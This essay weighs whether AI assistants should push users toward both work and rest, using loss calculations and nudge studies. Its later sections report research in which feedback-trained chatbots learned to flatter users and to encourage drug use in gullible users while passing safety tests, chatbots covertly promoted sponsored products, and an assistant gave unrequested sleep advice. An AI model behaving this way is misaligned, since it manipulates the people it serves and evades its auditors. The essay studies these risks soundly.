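A break could help both the student and the lawyer, though for opposite reasons. But they may not use it well. The student may close the chatbot and start watching a series, and the lawyer may switch to email. Both outcomes can count as successes for a message about time spent in the product.

An assistant would help more by asking what the person had meant to do with the afternoon. The student might then remember the exam, the lawyer might remember the walk, and the novelist could reply that everything is going to plan and ask not to be interrupted again. The question takes more effort to answer than a standard reminder, so an assistant should probably ask only people who have agreed to be asked.

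### Testing which way a model leans

Published instructions describe what a company intends, but the sleep messages show that a model can behave differently. Alongside its 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI released test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. These tests can show whether a model follows the Spec. A model could still do well on them while favouring work or rest, because the Spec's assumptions about users leave that choice open.

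A direct test would give a model many pairs of similar stories. In one story, the user planned to rest and now feels drawn to work. In the other, the user planned to work and now feels drawn to rest. In both, nothing else has changed and the user still endorses the plan. If the model supported 90 percent of the plans to work but only 60 percent of the plans to rest, it would lean toward work. Counting how often it recommends rest could not show this, because the right number depends on what the users had planned.

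The test would also need people like the painter, to see how often the model invents a problem. Some conversations would have to be long. Most of the people who complained about Claude had not asked whether they should go to bed. The advice came up while they were doing something else, so a test that asks for advice in a single message could easily miss it.

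## One-way and two-way correction compared

An assistant that corrects both impatience and excessive restraint may tell someone to relax when they already give in too easily, a mistake that an assistant correcting only impatience can't make. Whether two-way correction is worth this risk depends largely on how often the assistant misjudges people.

### The calculation

Suppose that 70 percent of users are like the student and err by 2 units toward impatience, while 30 percent are like the lawyer and err by 1 unit toward restraint. The harm to each user is the square of the remaining error, so an error of 2 causes 4 units of harm and an error of 1 causes 1. This is consistent with the earlier result that average loss grows with the square of the bias.

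If the assistant does nothing, the average loss is

0.7 × 2² + 0.3 × 1² = 3.1

If it pushes everyone 2 units toward patience, the impatient users reach their own standard, but the restrained users are now 3 units too strict:

0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 3² = 2.7

This barely improves on doing nothing, partly because the push is too strong. The best uniform push is 1.1 units toward patience, which equals the average error and reduces the loss to 1.89.

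Now suppose the assistant sorts users first, and misjudges a share e of each group. If it pushes only those it considers impatient, it misses some impatient users and makes some restrained users stricter:

0.7e × 4 + 0.3(1 − e) × 1 + 0.3e × 9 = 0.3 + 5.2e

If it also pushes those it considers restrained 1 unit toward rest, everyone it judges correctly ends up with no error, and everyone it misjudges ends up 3 units away:

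0.7e × 9 + 0.3e × 9 = 9e

Two-way correction therefore wins only if 9e is less than 0.3 + 5.2e, which means that e must be below about 8 percent.

The limit is low because the two policies differ only for users whom the assistant considers restrained. A push toward rest reduces a truly restrained user's loss by 1 unit, but it raises a misjudged impatient user's error from 2 to 3, which adds 5 units of loss. One wrong push cancels five right ones, so the assistant has to be right about at least five out of six people it tells to rest.

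Nobody has measured e for such an assistant, but 8 percent is a demanding standard. The one-sitting money tests that Halevy checked missed about half of the people who departed from their plans.

However, the two kinds of misjudgment need not be equally common. A cautious assistant might call people restrained only on strong evidence. It might then miss half of the restrained users but misjudge only 2 percent of the impatient ones. Out of 100 users, it would correctly push 15 toward rest, saving 15 units, and wrongly push 1.4, losing 7. Two-way correction can therefore work even if the assistant overlooks many of the people it could help.

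### Matching the push to the evidence

The assistant can also push less when it is less sure. A push of 0.1 toward rest leaves a restrained user 0.19 better off and a misjudged impatient user 0.41 worse off, so the assistant needs to be right only slightly more than twice as often as it is wrong for the push to help on average.

If q is the chance that a user whom the assistant considers restrained really is, the best push toward rest is

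q × 1 − (1 − q) × 2 = 3q − 2

This is positive when q is above two-thirds, which in the example means e is below about 18 percent. If e is 10 percent, q is 79 percent and the best push is 0.38 units. A push of that size might mean mentioning the planned walk once instead of sending repeated reminders.

| Share misjudged | Push only the impatient | Full push both ways | Push toward rest scaled to confidence |
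|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.34 | 1.80 | 1.34 (no push toward rest) |

The scaled push never does worse than pushing only the impatient, because the assistant can always set the push toward rest to zero. Behavioral Scientist's *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal* makes the same point, that it is sometimes best not to nudge.

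Two-way correction also looks better if the restrained users are further from their own standard. If their error is 2 units instead of 1, pushing only the impatient users leaves a loss of 1.2 + 6.4e, and a full push both ways leaves 16e. The full push then leaves the smaller loss when e is below 12.5 percent, a higher limit than with an error of 1 unit. Some push toward rest helps as long as e is below 30 percent.

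Two-way correction looks much worse if restrained users are rare. If they make up 5 percent of users, which may be closer to the truth than 30 percent, and everyone else is impatient, a full push toward rest helps only when e is about 1 percent or less. Even a small push helps only when e is below about 2.6 percent.

But many users would make neither error, and misjudging them does less damage. A full push toward rest harms a balanced person by 1 unit, not 5, and a push of 0.1 harms them by only 0.01. If most of the people an assistant wrongly classifies as restrained are balanced, gentle suggestions to rest carry little risk.

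### Unequal and irreversible harm

The original 8 percent limit applies when one unit of impatience does as much harm as one unit of restraint. The limit falls to about 4 percent if impatience does twice as much harm as restraint, and rises to about 15 percent if restraint does twice as much harm as impatience.

Some harms are also permanent. The lawyer can usually go walking next Saturday, but a recovering alcoholic may not recover from a relapse. Suppose one in a hundred wrong pushes toward indulgence causes 1,000 units of harm. This adds an average of 10 units to the harm from each wrong push, and the limit falls to about 3 percent. It is probably better to stop encouraging indulgence in people for whom a lapse is dangerous than to withhold suggestions from everyone.

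Restraint can do permanent harm too. If the friend the lawyer planned to walk with is dying, they may not get another chance to walk together. An assistant should therefore consider what a person could still put right later, rather than assume that erring toward restraint is safer.

Users can also ignore the assistant. If everyone ignores half of its prompts at random, both the benefits and the harms halve and the 8 percent limit stays the same. The limit changes if one group ignores the prompts more often than the other. If an impatient user usually recognises a suggestion to rest as a mistake and follows it only one time in five, the limit rises to 30 percent. But an impatient user may welcome the suggestion as an excuse to stop, while a lawyer with a strict rule may dismiss it. If all the misjudged users follow the suggestion and only half of the restrained ones do, the limit falls to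 about 4 percent.

### Averages and spread

Economists have studied the same problem in markets. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, show that a nudge can move the average choice in the right direction and still do harm, because it also changes how widely people's errors vary. In the simplest version of their model, the loss depends on

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of errors

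For the invented users, the loss is 1.1² + 1.89 = 3.1, where 1.89 is the variance. A uniform push can remove only the first term, so it could not bring the loss below 1.89. Pushing only the impatient users, with no misjudgments, cuts the variance to 0.21, and correcting both groups perfectly cuts it to zero.

One of their theoretical examples closely resembles symmetric debiasing. Two-thirds of consumers buy too much of a product and one-third buy too little, by the same amount. A nudge removes half of the first group's error and all of the second group's. The average squared error falls by five-sixths and nobody is worse off, but average consumption doesn't change, so an evaluator who looked only at average consumption would think the nudge had failed.

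Allcott and colleagues also warn that a nudge can remove one error and add another if people react to it unevenly. Suppose the assistant in the invented example never misjudges anyone, but its pushes miss their target by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The restrained users would then lose as much from these misses as they gain from the correction, so two-way correction would have no advantage over one-way correction.

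Their first experiment tested fuel-economy labels with 1,267 American car owners. Participants said how much they would pay each year to lease various cars if fuel were free. The researchers subtracted each person's likely fuel costs, based on their mileage and fuel prices, to find what the cars should be worth to them. They compared these values with what participants said they would pay if they had to pay for fuel. Participants earned more for choices that matched their earlier answers.

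On average, participants overvalued a car that gets 23 miles per gallon by $135 a year, relative to one that gets 30. The errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of $735, and some people undervalued the less efficient car. Labels reduced what people would pay for it by an average of $59, but this effect also varied widely, with a standard deviation of $174, and had no clear relation to how wrong a person had been.

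In the second experiment, 2,619 people chose between sugary and sugar-free drinks, and about a fifth received drinks they had chosen. The researchers estimated each person's bias from a nutrition quiz and from whether they said they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. The labels reduced demand, but they were poorly targeted in the way Sunstein described. Graphic warnings had just over a third as much effect on people who said they "definitely" drank too much as on everyone else.

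| | Cars, per year | Drinks, per 12-pack |
|---|---|---|
| Average overvaluation by buyers | $135 | $2.56 |
| Cost to other people | $50 | $1.22 |
| Average reduction in what people would pay | $59 | $0.43 |
| Net benefit if everyone had reacted equally | $4.36 | $0.18 |
| Estimated net benefit | −$0.07 | $0.11 |
| Net benefit alongside the best possible tax | −$4.43 | −$0.07 |

In both experiments, differences in how people reacted offset part or all of the benefit from moving the average. If a tax has already corrected the average, only the harm from those differences remains. The same might be true for an assistant if an employer already enrols everyone in a pension by default. Another general push to save would add little, but finding the few people for whom the default is badly wrong could still help.

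The estimate for cars is too uncertain to show whether the labels did good or harm. Changing the estimated relation between people's errors and their reactions to the labels by one standard error would move the result by about $13 in either direction. The car choices were also hypothetical, and the estimate of bias in the drinks experiment depends on strong assumptions about what the survey answers mean. Allcott and colleagues don't expect their exact figures to hold in other settings, but they do expect how much reactions vary to matter in many of them.

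People who make rules for others may overlook excessive restraint. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Grossmann (2026) had about 2,700 Americans set limits for someone playing a game of chance, in which opening more boxes could win more money but risked losing everything. On average, participants thought players should open 9.6 of the 25 boxes. They predicted that a day's delay would make a typical player open about one box fewer, regardless of how many boxes they considered ideal. The few whose ideal was above about 16 boxes were therefore predicting that delay would make the choice worse. These predictions don't show what delay does, but they fit a view of delay as a push in one direction.

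### Who responds to a nudge

The invented example assumes that a push affects everyone it reaches equally. *Nudges that hurt those already hurting* (Thunström, Gilbert and Jones Ritten, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which a one-way nudge changed spending only among people who should have kept theirs the same. The nudge reminded shoppers that spending less would leave them more money for other purchases. The participants were deciding how much extra to pay for local honey, according to a university press release, *Research suggests budget reminders cause unexpected consumer behavior* (2017).

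Tightwads, who spend less than they would like to, cut their spending further, while spendthrifts, who spend more than they would like to, didn't change theirs. If a push toward patience had the same effect on the invented users, the loss would rise from 3.1 to 5.5.

Thunström and colleagues then tried a nudge meant to encourage spending. Participants took it as another reminder about money, and again only the tightwads spent less. A suggestion to rest could backfire in the same way if it reminds the lawyer how much work is left. A designer therefore has to check whether a prompt moves people in the intended direction.

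An earlier experiment found the opposite pattern. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, asked 300 people online to choose between a $700 stereo and a $1,000 one. Some also read that the cheaper stereo would leave them $300 in cash. This reminder raised the share of spendthrifts choosing the cheaper stereo from 41 to 87 percent. The share of tightwads choosing it rose from 65 to 80 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The reminder mostly affected the people it might help, perhaps because tightwads already think about what else they could do with the money.

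*Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) combined 39 experiments with such reminders and found a real but small average effect; the 2009 results were unusually large. This suggests that the jump among spendthrifts was overestimated, but it doesn't show which group responds more. Other nudges do seem to reach people who need help. *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?* (Mrkva, Posner and colleagues, 2021) found that many kinds of nudge had more effect on people with less money, financial knowledge or numerical skill. Having less of these is not the same as having a self-control problem, so a designer would still have to test each prompt on both impatient and restrained users.

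### Personalised nudges

Personalising a nudge could mean changing its wording, its strength or who receives it. Choosing who receives it can make a large difference. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) studied reports that compare a household's energy use with that of other households, and estimated that sending them only to the right households would double the welfare gain.

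The people who seem to need help most are not always the best ones to target. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed reminders to more than 53,000 New York college students about renewing their financial aid. In 2017, reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37 to 43 percent. If the college could remind only half of the students, choosing mainly those with a middling chance of applying would keep about 75 percent of the benefit, perhaps because many of them needed only a small push to finish. Choosing those least likely to apply would work very badly.

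This suggests that an assistant may go wrong by picking out the most extreme cases. A lawyer who has worked every weekend for ten years may be the least likely to respond to a suggestion, while one who cancels every other walk may need only a reminder. Smith School of Business' *When a nudge can hurt the disadvantaged*, an article about letters to New Yorkers with unpaid parking tickets, recommends choosing recipients by their past behaviour. Past behaviour may show who has a problem, but the college experiment suggests that finding out whom a letter would help requires a trial.

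Personalised wording doesn't guarantee that a message helps the right people either. In a field experiment on saving electricity and hot water, *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) found that the more effective of two treatments had its largest estimated effects on people who already scored higher on environmental attitudes. An assistant that wrote eloquently about the value of discipline might likewise affect the lawyer most.

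### Asking instead of inferring

The assistant can ask users instead of guessing from their behaviour. Suppose it misjudges 10 percent of each group and asks everyone it considers restrained whether they have been too strict with themselves or too lax. If they all answer correctly, it can correct each of them the right way. Asking is worthwhile unless the annoyance exceeds about 1.5 units per person. That threshold is higher than the 1 unit a restrained user loses when nobody helps.

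Imperfect answers can still be useful. Suppose 10 percent of people answer wrongly, independently of the assistant's own mistakes. Out of 100 users, about 24 restrained ones will describe themselves as too strict and be judged so by the assistant, compared with fewer than one impatient user. The assistant would then be right in about 97 percent of the cases where it told someone to rest, well above the five in six it needs for a full push.

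The assumption of independence is optimistic. If years of overwork mislead the assistant into thinking that a lawyer simply loves the job, they may have convinced the lawyer too. An impatient student may sincerely report being overworked after a few late nights. In such cases the person's answer repeats the assistant's mistake, and the 97 percent figure is too high.

*Personalized nudging* (2020) argues that personalisation need not depend on big data, although better access to data creates more opportunities for it. In the car experiment, one label used the mileage and fuel price that each person reported. In principle, this label could correct errors in both directions. But its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the other labels, so the experiment showed no clear benefit from accurate personal information.

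The wording of a question can also push people toward a choice. Keinan and Kivetz changed what people bought by asking them about regret in ten years. "Is this how you meant to spend Saturday?" is more neutral than "Won't you regret missing the walk?", and someone like the painter can answer it with one word.

The assistant can also reuse the answer. If a question causes 1 unit of annoyance and its answer guides ten weekends, the annoyance averages only 0.1 per weekend. But the answer may go out of date sooner, for example when a trial ends or a friend falls ill, so the user should be able to change it at any time.

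## How correction can tip into hedonism

The loss calculation treated an assistant's misjudgments as accidents, but developers may end up reinforcing those that please users or make money. An assistant allowed to encourage indulgence could therefore come to encourage too much of it. This would be *overcorrection*, a correction that leaves a person further from their own standard, or past it on the other side. A lawyer who wanted one free Saturday a month might end up going to a spa every weekend and neglecting a case.

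### Sales and longer sessions

A lawyer who needs a break may benefit equally from a walk with friends or a massage, but only the massage could earn the assistant's provider a commission or an advertising fee. A provider that takes such fees has a reason to favour the massage, and to suggest it even to people who don't need a break. Sunstein warns that self-interested companies could use choice engines to exploit people's biases, and calls for legal safeguards.

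Advertising in chatbots is already a large business. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after their launch. By October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

These figures don't show that advertisers influence ChatGPT's advice. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes the replies and another selects the ads. But the second system chooses ads to match the conversation, so if ChatGPT suggests a massage, an ad for a spa may follow.

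Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a chatbot does the selling. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers each choose a book from a real catalogue. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways.

| How the sponsored books appeared | Readers who chose one | Accuracy at identifying them |
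|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone picking at random would have chosen a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, people chose sponsored books nearly three times as often as they did with ordinary search. The warning and labels lowered that rate by less than 6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

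The readers may not have been worse off. The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and readers in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered $1 instead. Once the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. So a chatbot can steer people between similar products, but talking someone into a treat they had resolved to avoid is probably harder.

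Providers can also gain from longer conversations, which leave more room for ads and may keep people subscribing. A provider that rewarded longer sessions would therefore tend to favour pleasures that keep people at the screen, such as planning a luxury holiday, over advice that ends the session, such as a suggestion to go to bed.

### Approval in the moment

Developers train chatbots partly on ratings of their replies, and people usually give those ratings straight away. On Saturday the student wants to watch the series, so they will probably like a reply that says they deserve the afternoon off. The lawyer feels drawn to the office, so they will probably like one that admires their dedication. Training on both ratings would teach a chatbot to encourage each person's usual mistake.

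Correcting excessive restraint would produce too much indulgence mainly in people who are already impatient, but they are probably the larger group. Flattering users about hard work is also a risk. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user invites the chatbot to present the user's strain or imbalance as admirable.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how quickly training on approval can go wrong. They had language models play the users of a small chatbot and rate its replies. Some of these simulated users badly wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot supported them. Almost all of the chatbot's replies were sensible at first, but after a few rounds of training it was encouraging these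 users.

In a further test, only a small minority of the simulated users rewarded bad advice. Even when they made up just 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background, such as signs of gullibility, and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor who tested it on ordinary users could have concluded that it was safe. Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiment shows what can happen if some people reward permission, not how many do.

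Some real users seem to do this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort people's beliefs or take over judgments and decisions that should express their own values. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

But when Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got more approval than average. In some, users repeatedly asked permission for basic decisions, including financial ones. The study was not about treats, and people who rate a chatbot may not be typical.

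Experiments on flattering advice give more direct evidence of what people like. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past, and the chatbot either took their side or did not.

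People whose chatbot took their side in a quarrel felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and were less willing to repair the relationship, by about half a point. Across the three experiments, people rated flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality. In two of them, people were also 13 percent more willing to come back for advice. The experiments dealt with quarrels rather than indulgences, but someone asking whether to skip revision may be just as pleased to hear yes.

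In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the one that agreed. These people were more likely than the others to say their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

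People can like advice without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people made a real decision about a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They found the chatbot more convincing, trustworthy and sycophantic than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. A chatbot's approval may therefore do less harm than the chatbot's popularity suggests. It may also do less good, since a lawyer who likes being told to take a break could still go to the office.

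### Whether one treat leads to another

One approved treat could make the next easier to justify. If each treat has a chance r of leading to one more, a single approved treat leads on average to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

treats. With r at 0.1, the total is about 1.1, which hardly matters. With r at 0.8, it is 5, which could ruin a diet.

Psychologists use the term *self-licensing* for finding a reason that seems to permit an indulgence. *Thinking before sinning* cites experiments in which effort, achievement, altruism or earlier restraint provided the reason. People may eat less healthily after exercise, for instance, because they feel they deserve a reward, according to *Development of a scale to measure reasons for eating less healthily*. An assistant that told the student "you've worked hard all week, you deserve this" would supply such a reason.

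A related idea, *moral licensing*, is that people behave less well after doing something good. The evidence for it has weakened considerably. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports failed replications with 105, 150 and 940 participants. Netík, Vaškovicová and colleagues (2022), in *Replication of Uzma Khan & Ravi Dhar (2006)*, could not reproduce the well-known finding that people who imagined doing volunteer work were more likely to choose a luxury. This second paper is more relevant here because the original study was about treats.

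Earlier reviews estimated the moral licensing effect at just over 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers also tend to publish positive results, which inflates average effect sizes. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this bias and got 0.18 by one method and −0.05 by another.

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found that moral licensing depended on whether anyone was watching. The corrected effect was 0.51 standard deviations when people knew that others could see their choices and −0.01 when nobody could. The first estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.79, because only 546 people were in that group.

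If users feel watched by an assistant that remembers what they did all week, its praise might license more indulgence than a private thought would, but this is speculation. Rotella and colleagues also left out studies of self-control and consumer choices, so their results don't show whether eating one dessert makes a person more likely to eat another.

Studies of eating bear more directly on this question. In *Dynamics of self-control during choice and post-choice consumption quantity*, people who chose an unhealthy food did not then eat too much of it. Prinsen et al., who followed people's eating in daily life, suggest that self-licensing, or finding an excuse to indulge, can support self-control after a first failure. Perhaps people who have an excuse for eating one biscuit see no reason to abandon their diet.

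The wording of praise may matter. Wilcox, Kramer and Sen (2011), in *Indulgence or Self-Control*, found that pride led people to indulge when it gave them a sense of achievement, but to make virtuous choices when it made them more self-aware. "You've earned it" appeals to achievement, so an assistant might do better to ask how someone wants to spend the evening. For most people, r is probably small, but it may not be for someone for whom one drink or one bet can lead to many.

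### Rules that protect recovery

Suppose a man who once lost his savings to gambling refuses to join a $2 office sweepstake. He never makes exceptions, the invitation makes him anxious, and joining would cost him almost nothing. An assistant looking for overcontrol might treat these facts as strong reasons to encourage him. It may have no information about the lost savings, because people don't always tell software about an addiction.

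Persuading him to join could weaken the personal rule that keeps him from gambling, so the assistant would be risking another disaster to give him a few minutes of office fun.

The psychologist Alan Marlatt described how a lapse can grow into a relapse when people take it as proof that they have no willpower. This suggests that the timing of permission matters. Giving a recovering gambler permission before his first bet weakens his rule against betting, but reminding him afterwards that one bet need not end his recovery could help him stop there, much as Prinsen et al. suggest for eating. If he learns that the assistant always forgives him, though, he may start counting on forgiveness before he bets.

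There is little evidence on how assistants affect people in recovery. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to stop mentioning the harms of drug use to simulated users who wanted encouragement. That shows how a chatbot might behave, but no study seems to have followed real people in recovery after an assistant suggested an exception.

### When the standard itself moves

An assistant can also hide its own mistakes by changing what a person thinks is right. Suppose someone wants to watch television on two evenings a week but watches on three, an error of one evening. If the assistant persuades them that three is fine, the error disappears from its records even though they still watch on three. The assistant could then persuade them that four is fine too.

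Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that an assistant that tries to satisfy people's preferences cannot avoid shaping those preferences, because people form them partly by acting and by using tools. They want developers to measure and limit this influence, so that people's values change only in ways those people endorse on reflection. They support this with research on how preferences change, but have not tested it in an assistant.

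In its critique of Sunstein, Cosmos Institute calls the problem "constitutional drift", meaning that the system takes over setting the person's priorities. The person may experience this as self-improvement. The more often they accept good recommendations, the less they practise judging for themselves, and the more sensible it seems to accept the next one.

Some changes of standard reflect learning rather than drift. A lawyer who takes five Saturdays off and enjoys them may reasonably decide to take more, having learned how much they like free Saturdays. But their enjoyment is imperfect evidence of learning. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure beforehand, so the lawyer might have grown just as fond of working those five Saturdays if they had chosen that instead.

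A longer experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those who used the flattering chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people.

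About two-fifths of this difference was linked to how close the chatbot came to real people in making participants feel understood. The chatbot may therefore have raised the standard by which they judged their friends. But the effect was small, and participants who used the flattering chatbot felt no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one. The researchers did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind about how much work or pleasure was right for them.

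### When caution restores the one-way design

A designer who worries about this may let the assistant encourage a treat only when it is almost certain that the person needs one. If the assistant helps with extra work without a similar check, the debiasing is again one-directional. For example, a lawyer who asks for help with a contract on Saturday would get it at once, but would have to justify going for a walk.

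Money and users' approval can also be incentives to encourage work. A provider that charges law firms by usage earns more when lawyers draft contracts all weekend, and an exhausted person may like hearing that their exhaustion is admirable. So an assistant that checks a person's plan before suggesting a treat should also check it before encouraging a late night at the office.

Rest also differs from indulgence. Sleeping, taking a rest day or seeing a friend usually involves no purchase and little risk of addiction, and can serve long-term goals too. An assistant could encourage planned rest fairly freely and be more careful about shopping or alcohol. That would be enough for the lawyer, who only wanted to go walking, but a ban on suggesting any purchase would leave tightwads who wish they could enjoy spending money without help.

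### Safeguards against overcorrection

People could set limits in advance, such as spending no more than $100 a month on treats. A limit on work, such as keeping at least one Saturday free each month, would guard against too much restraint. A one-day cooling-off period would make it harder to lift a limit on impulse. Gym contracts changed behaviour, but there seem to be no trials of an assistant that applies both kinds of limit. Some users would probably agree to limits they don't need, as some gym members did.

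Prompts can refer to the person's own plan rather than to pleasure in general. "You planned to go walking at ten" helps the lawyer and gives the student no excuse, whereas "you deserve a break" could lead both to spend the time on the sofa. Intent Assistant, which compares what is on people's screens with what they said they would do, reduced distraction in a small trial. This safeguard therefore has some support for work but none yet for rest.

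In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of chatbots' feedback styles, some participants imagined that they had decided to spend less but now intended to buy a larger television. Researchers could easily reverse the scenario: someone has saved for the television but now feels too guilty to buy it. But reminding people of their plans won't help those whose plans are too strict or too lax.

Asking a question before giving advice lets people say what they want before the assistant influences them. But people may hear even a neutral reply as permission. Although Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral chatbot, they note that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a neutral chatbot that presented several points of view. It avoided some of the effects of flattery, but people were less keen to keep talking to it. Neither study tested whether questions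 lead to better decisions about rest or treats.

Asking people again after days and months would show whether they still approve of what they did. Developers could train the assistant on these later judgments instead of the immediate ones. The assistant would have to ask about refused treats and weekends spent working as well as purchases, or it would miss regrets about excessive restraint.

The longest follow-up in any of these chatbot experiments was three weeks, and it did not measure regret about particular treats. People's later answers are also imperfect, because guilt fades and people grow fonder of what they chose. Saving the person's original standard in their own words would help them see whether it has changed and say why.

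Separating advice from sales looks more promising than labelling ads. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, labels did little to reduce a persuasive chatbot's influence. But when the chatbot described sponsored books neutrally, people chose them only slightly more often than they did with ordinary search. This suggests a provider can prevent much of the harm by never instructing the model to promote anything.

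OpenAI's separate system for selecting ads is a step in this direction, but it still uses the conversation. A stricter provider could show no ads when someone is discussing stress, rest or spending. No trial seems to have measured whether this reduces unwanted indulgence, and the provider could still profit from longer sessions.

Finally, the assistant could be designed never to argue for relaxing a rule in some domains, such as alcohol, drugs and gambling. This would protect the man who refuses the sweepstake, and the assistant wouldn't have to guess his history. But this approach would work badly for food. Someone with anorexia may have strict rules about eating that are part of the illness, and an assistant that never questioned those rules could do serious harm. The assistant would do better to encourage that person to see a doctor than to defend the rules or suggest a dessert.

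A written ban may also fail if developers keep training on approval. Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training, which did little to reduce the harmful replies but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. A developer would therefore have to test the ban directly, with simulated users who have given up drinking or gambling and plead for one exception.
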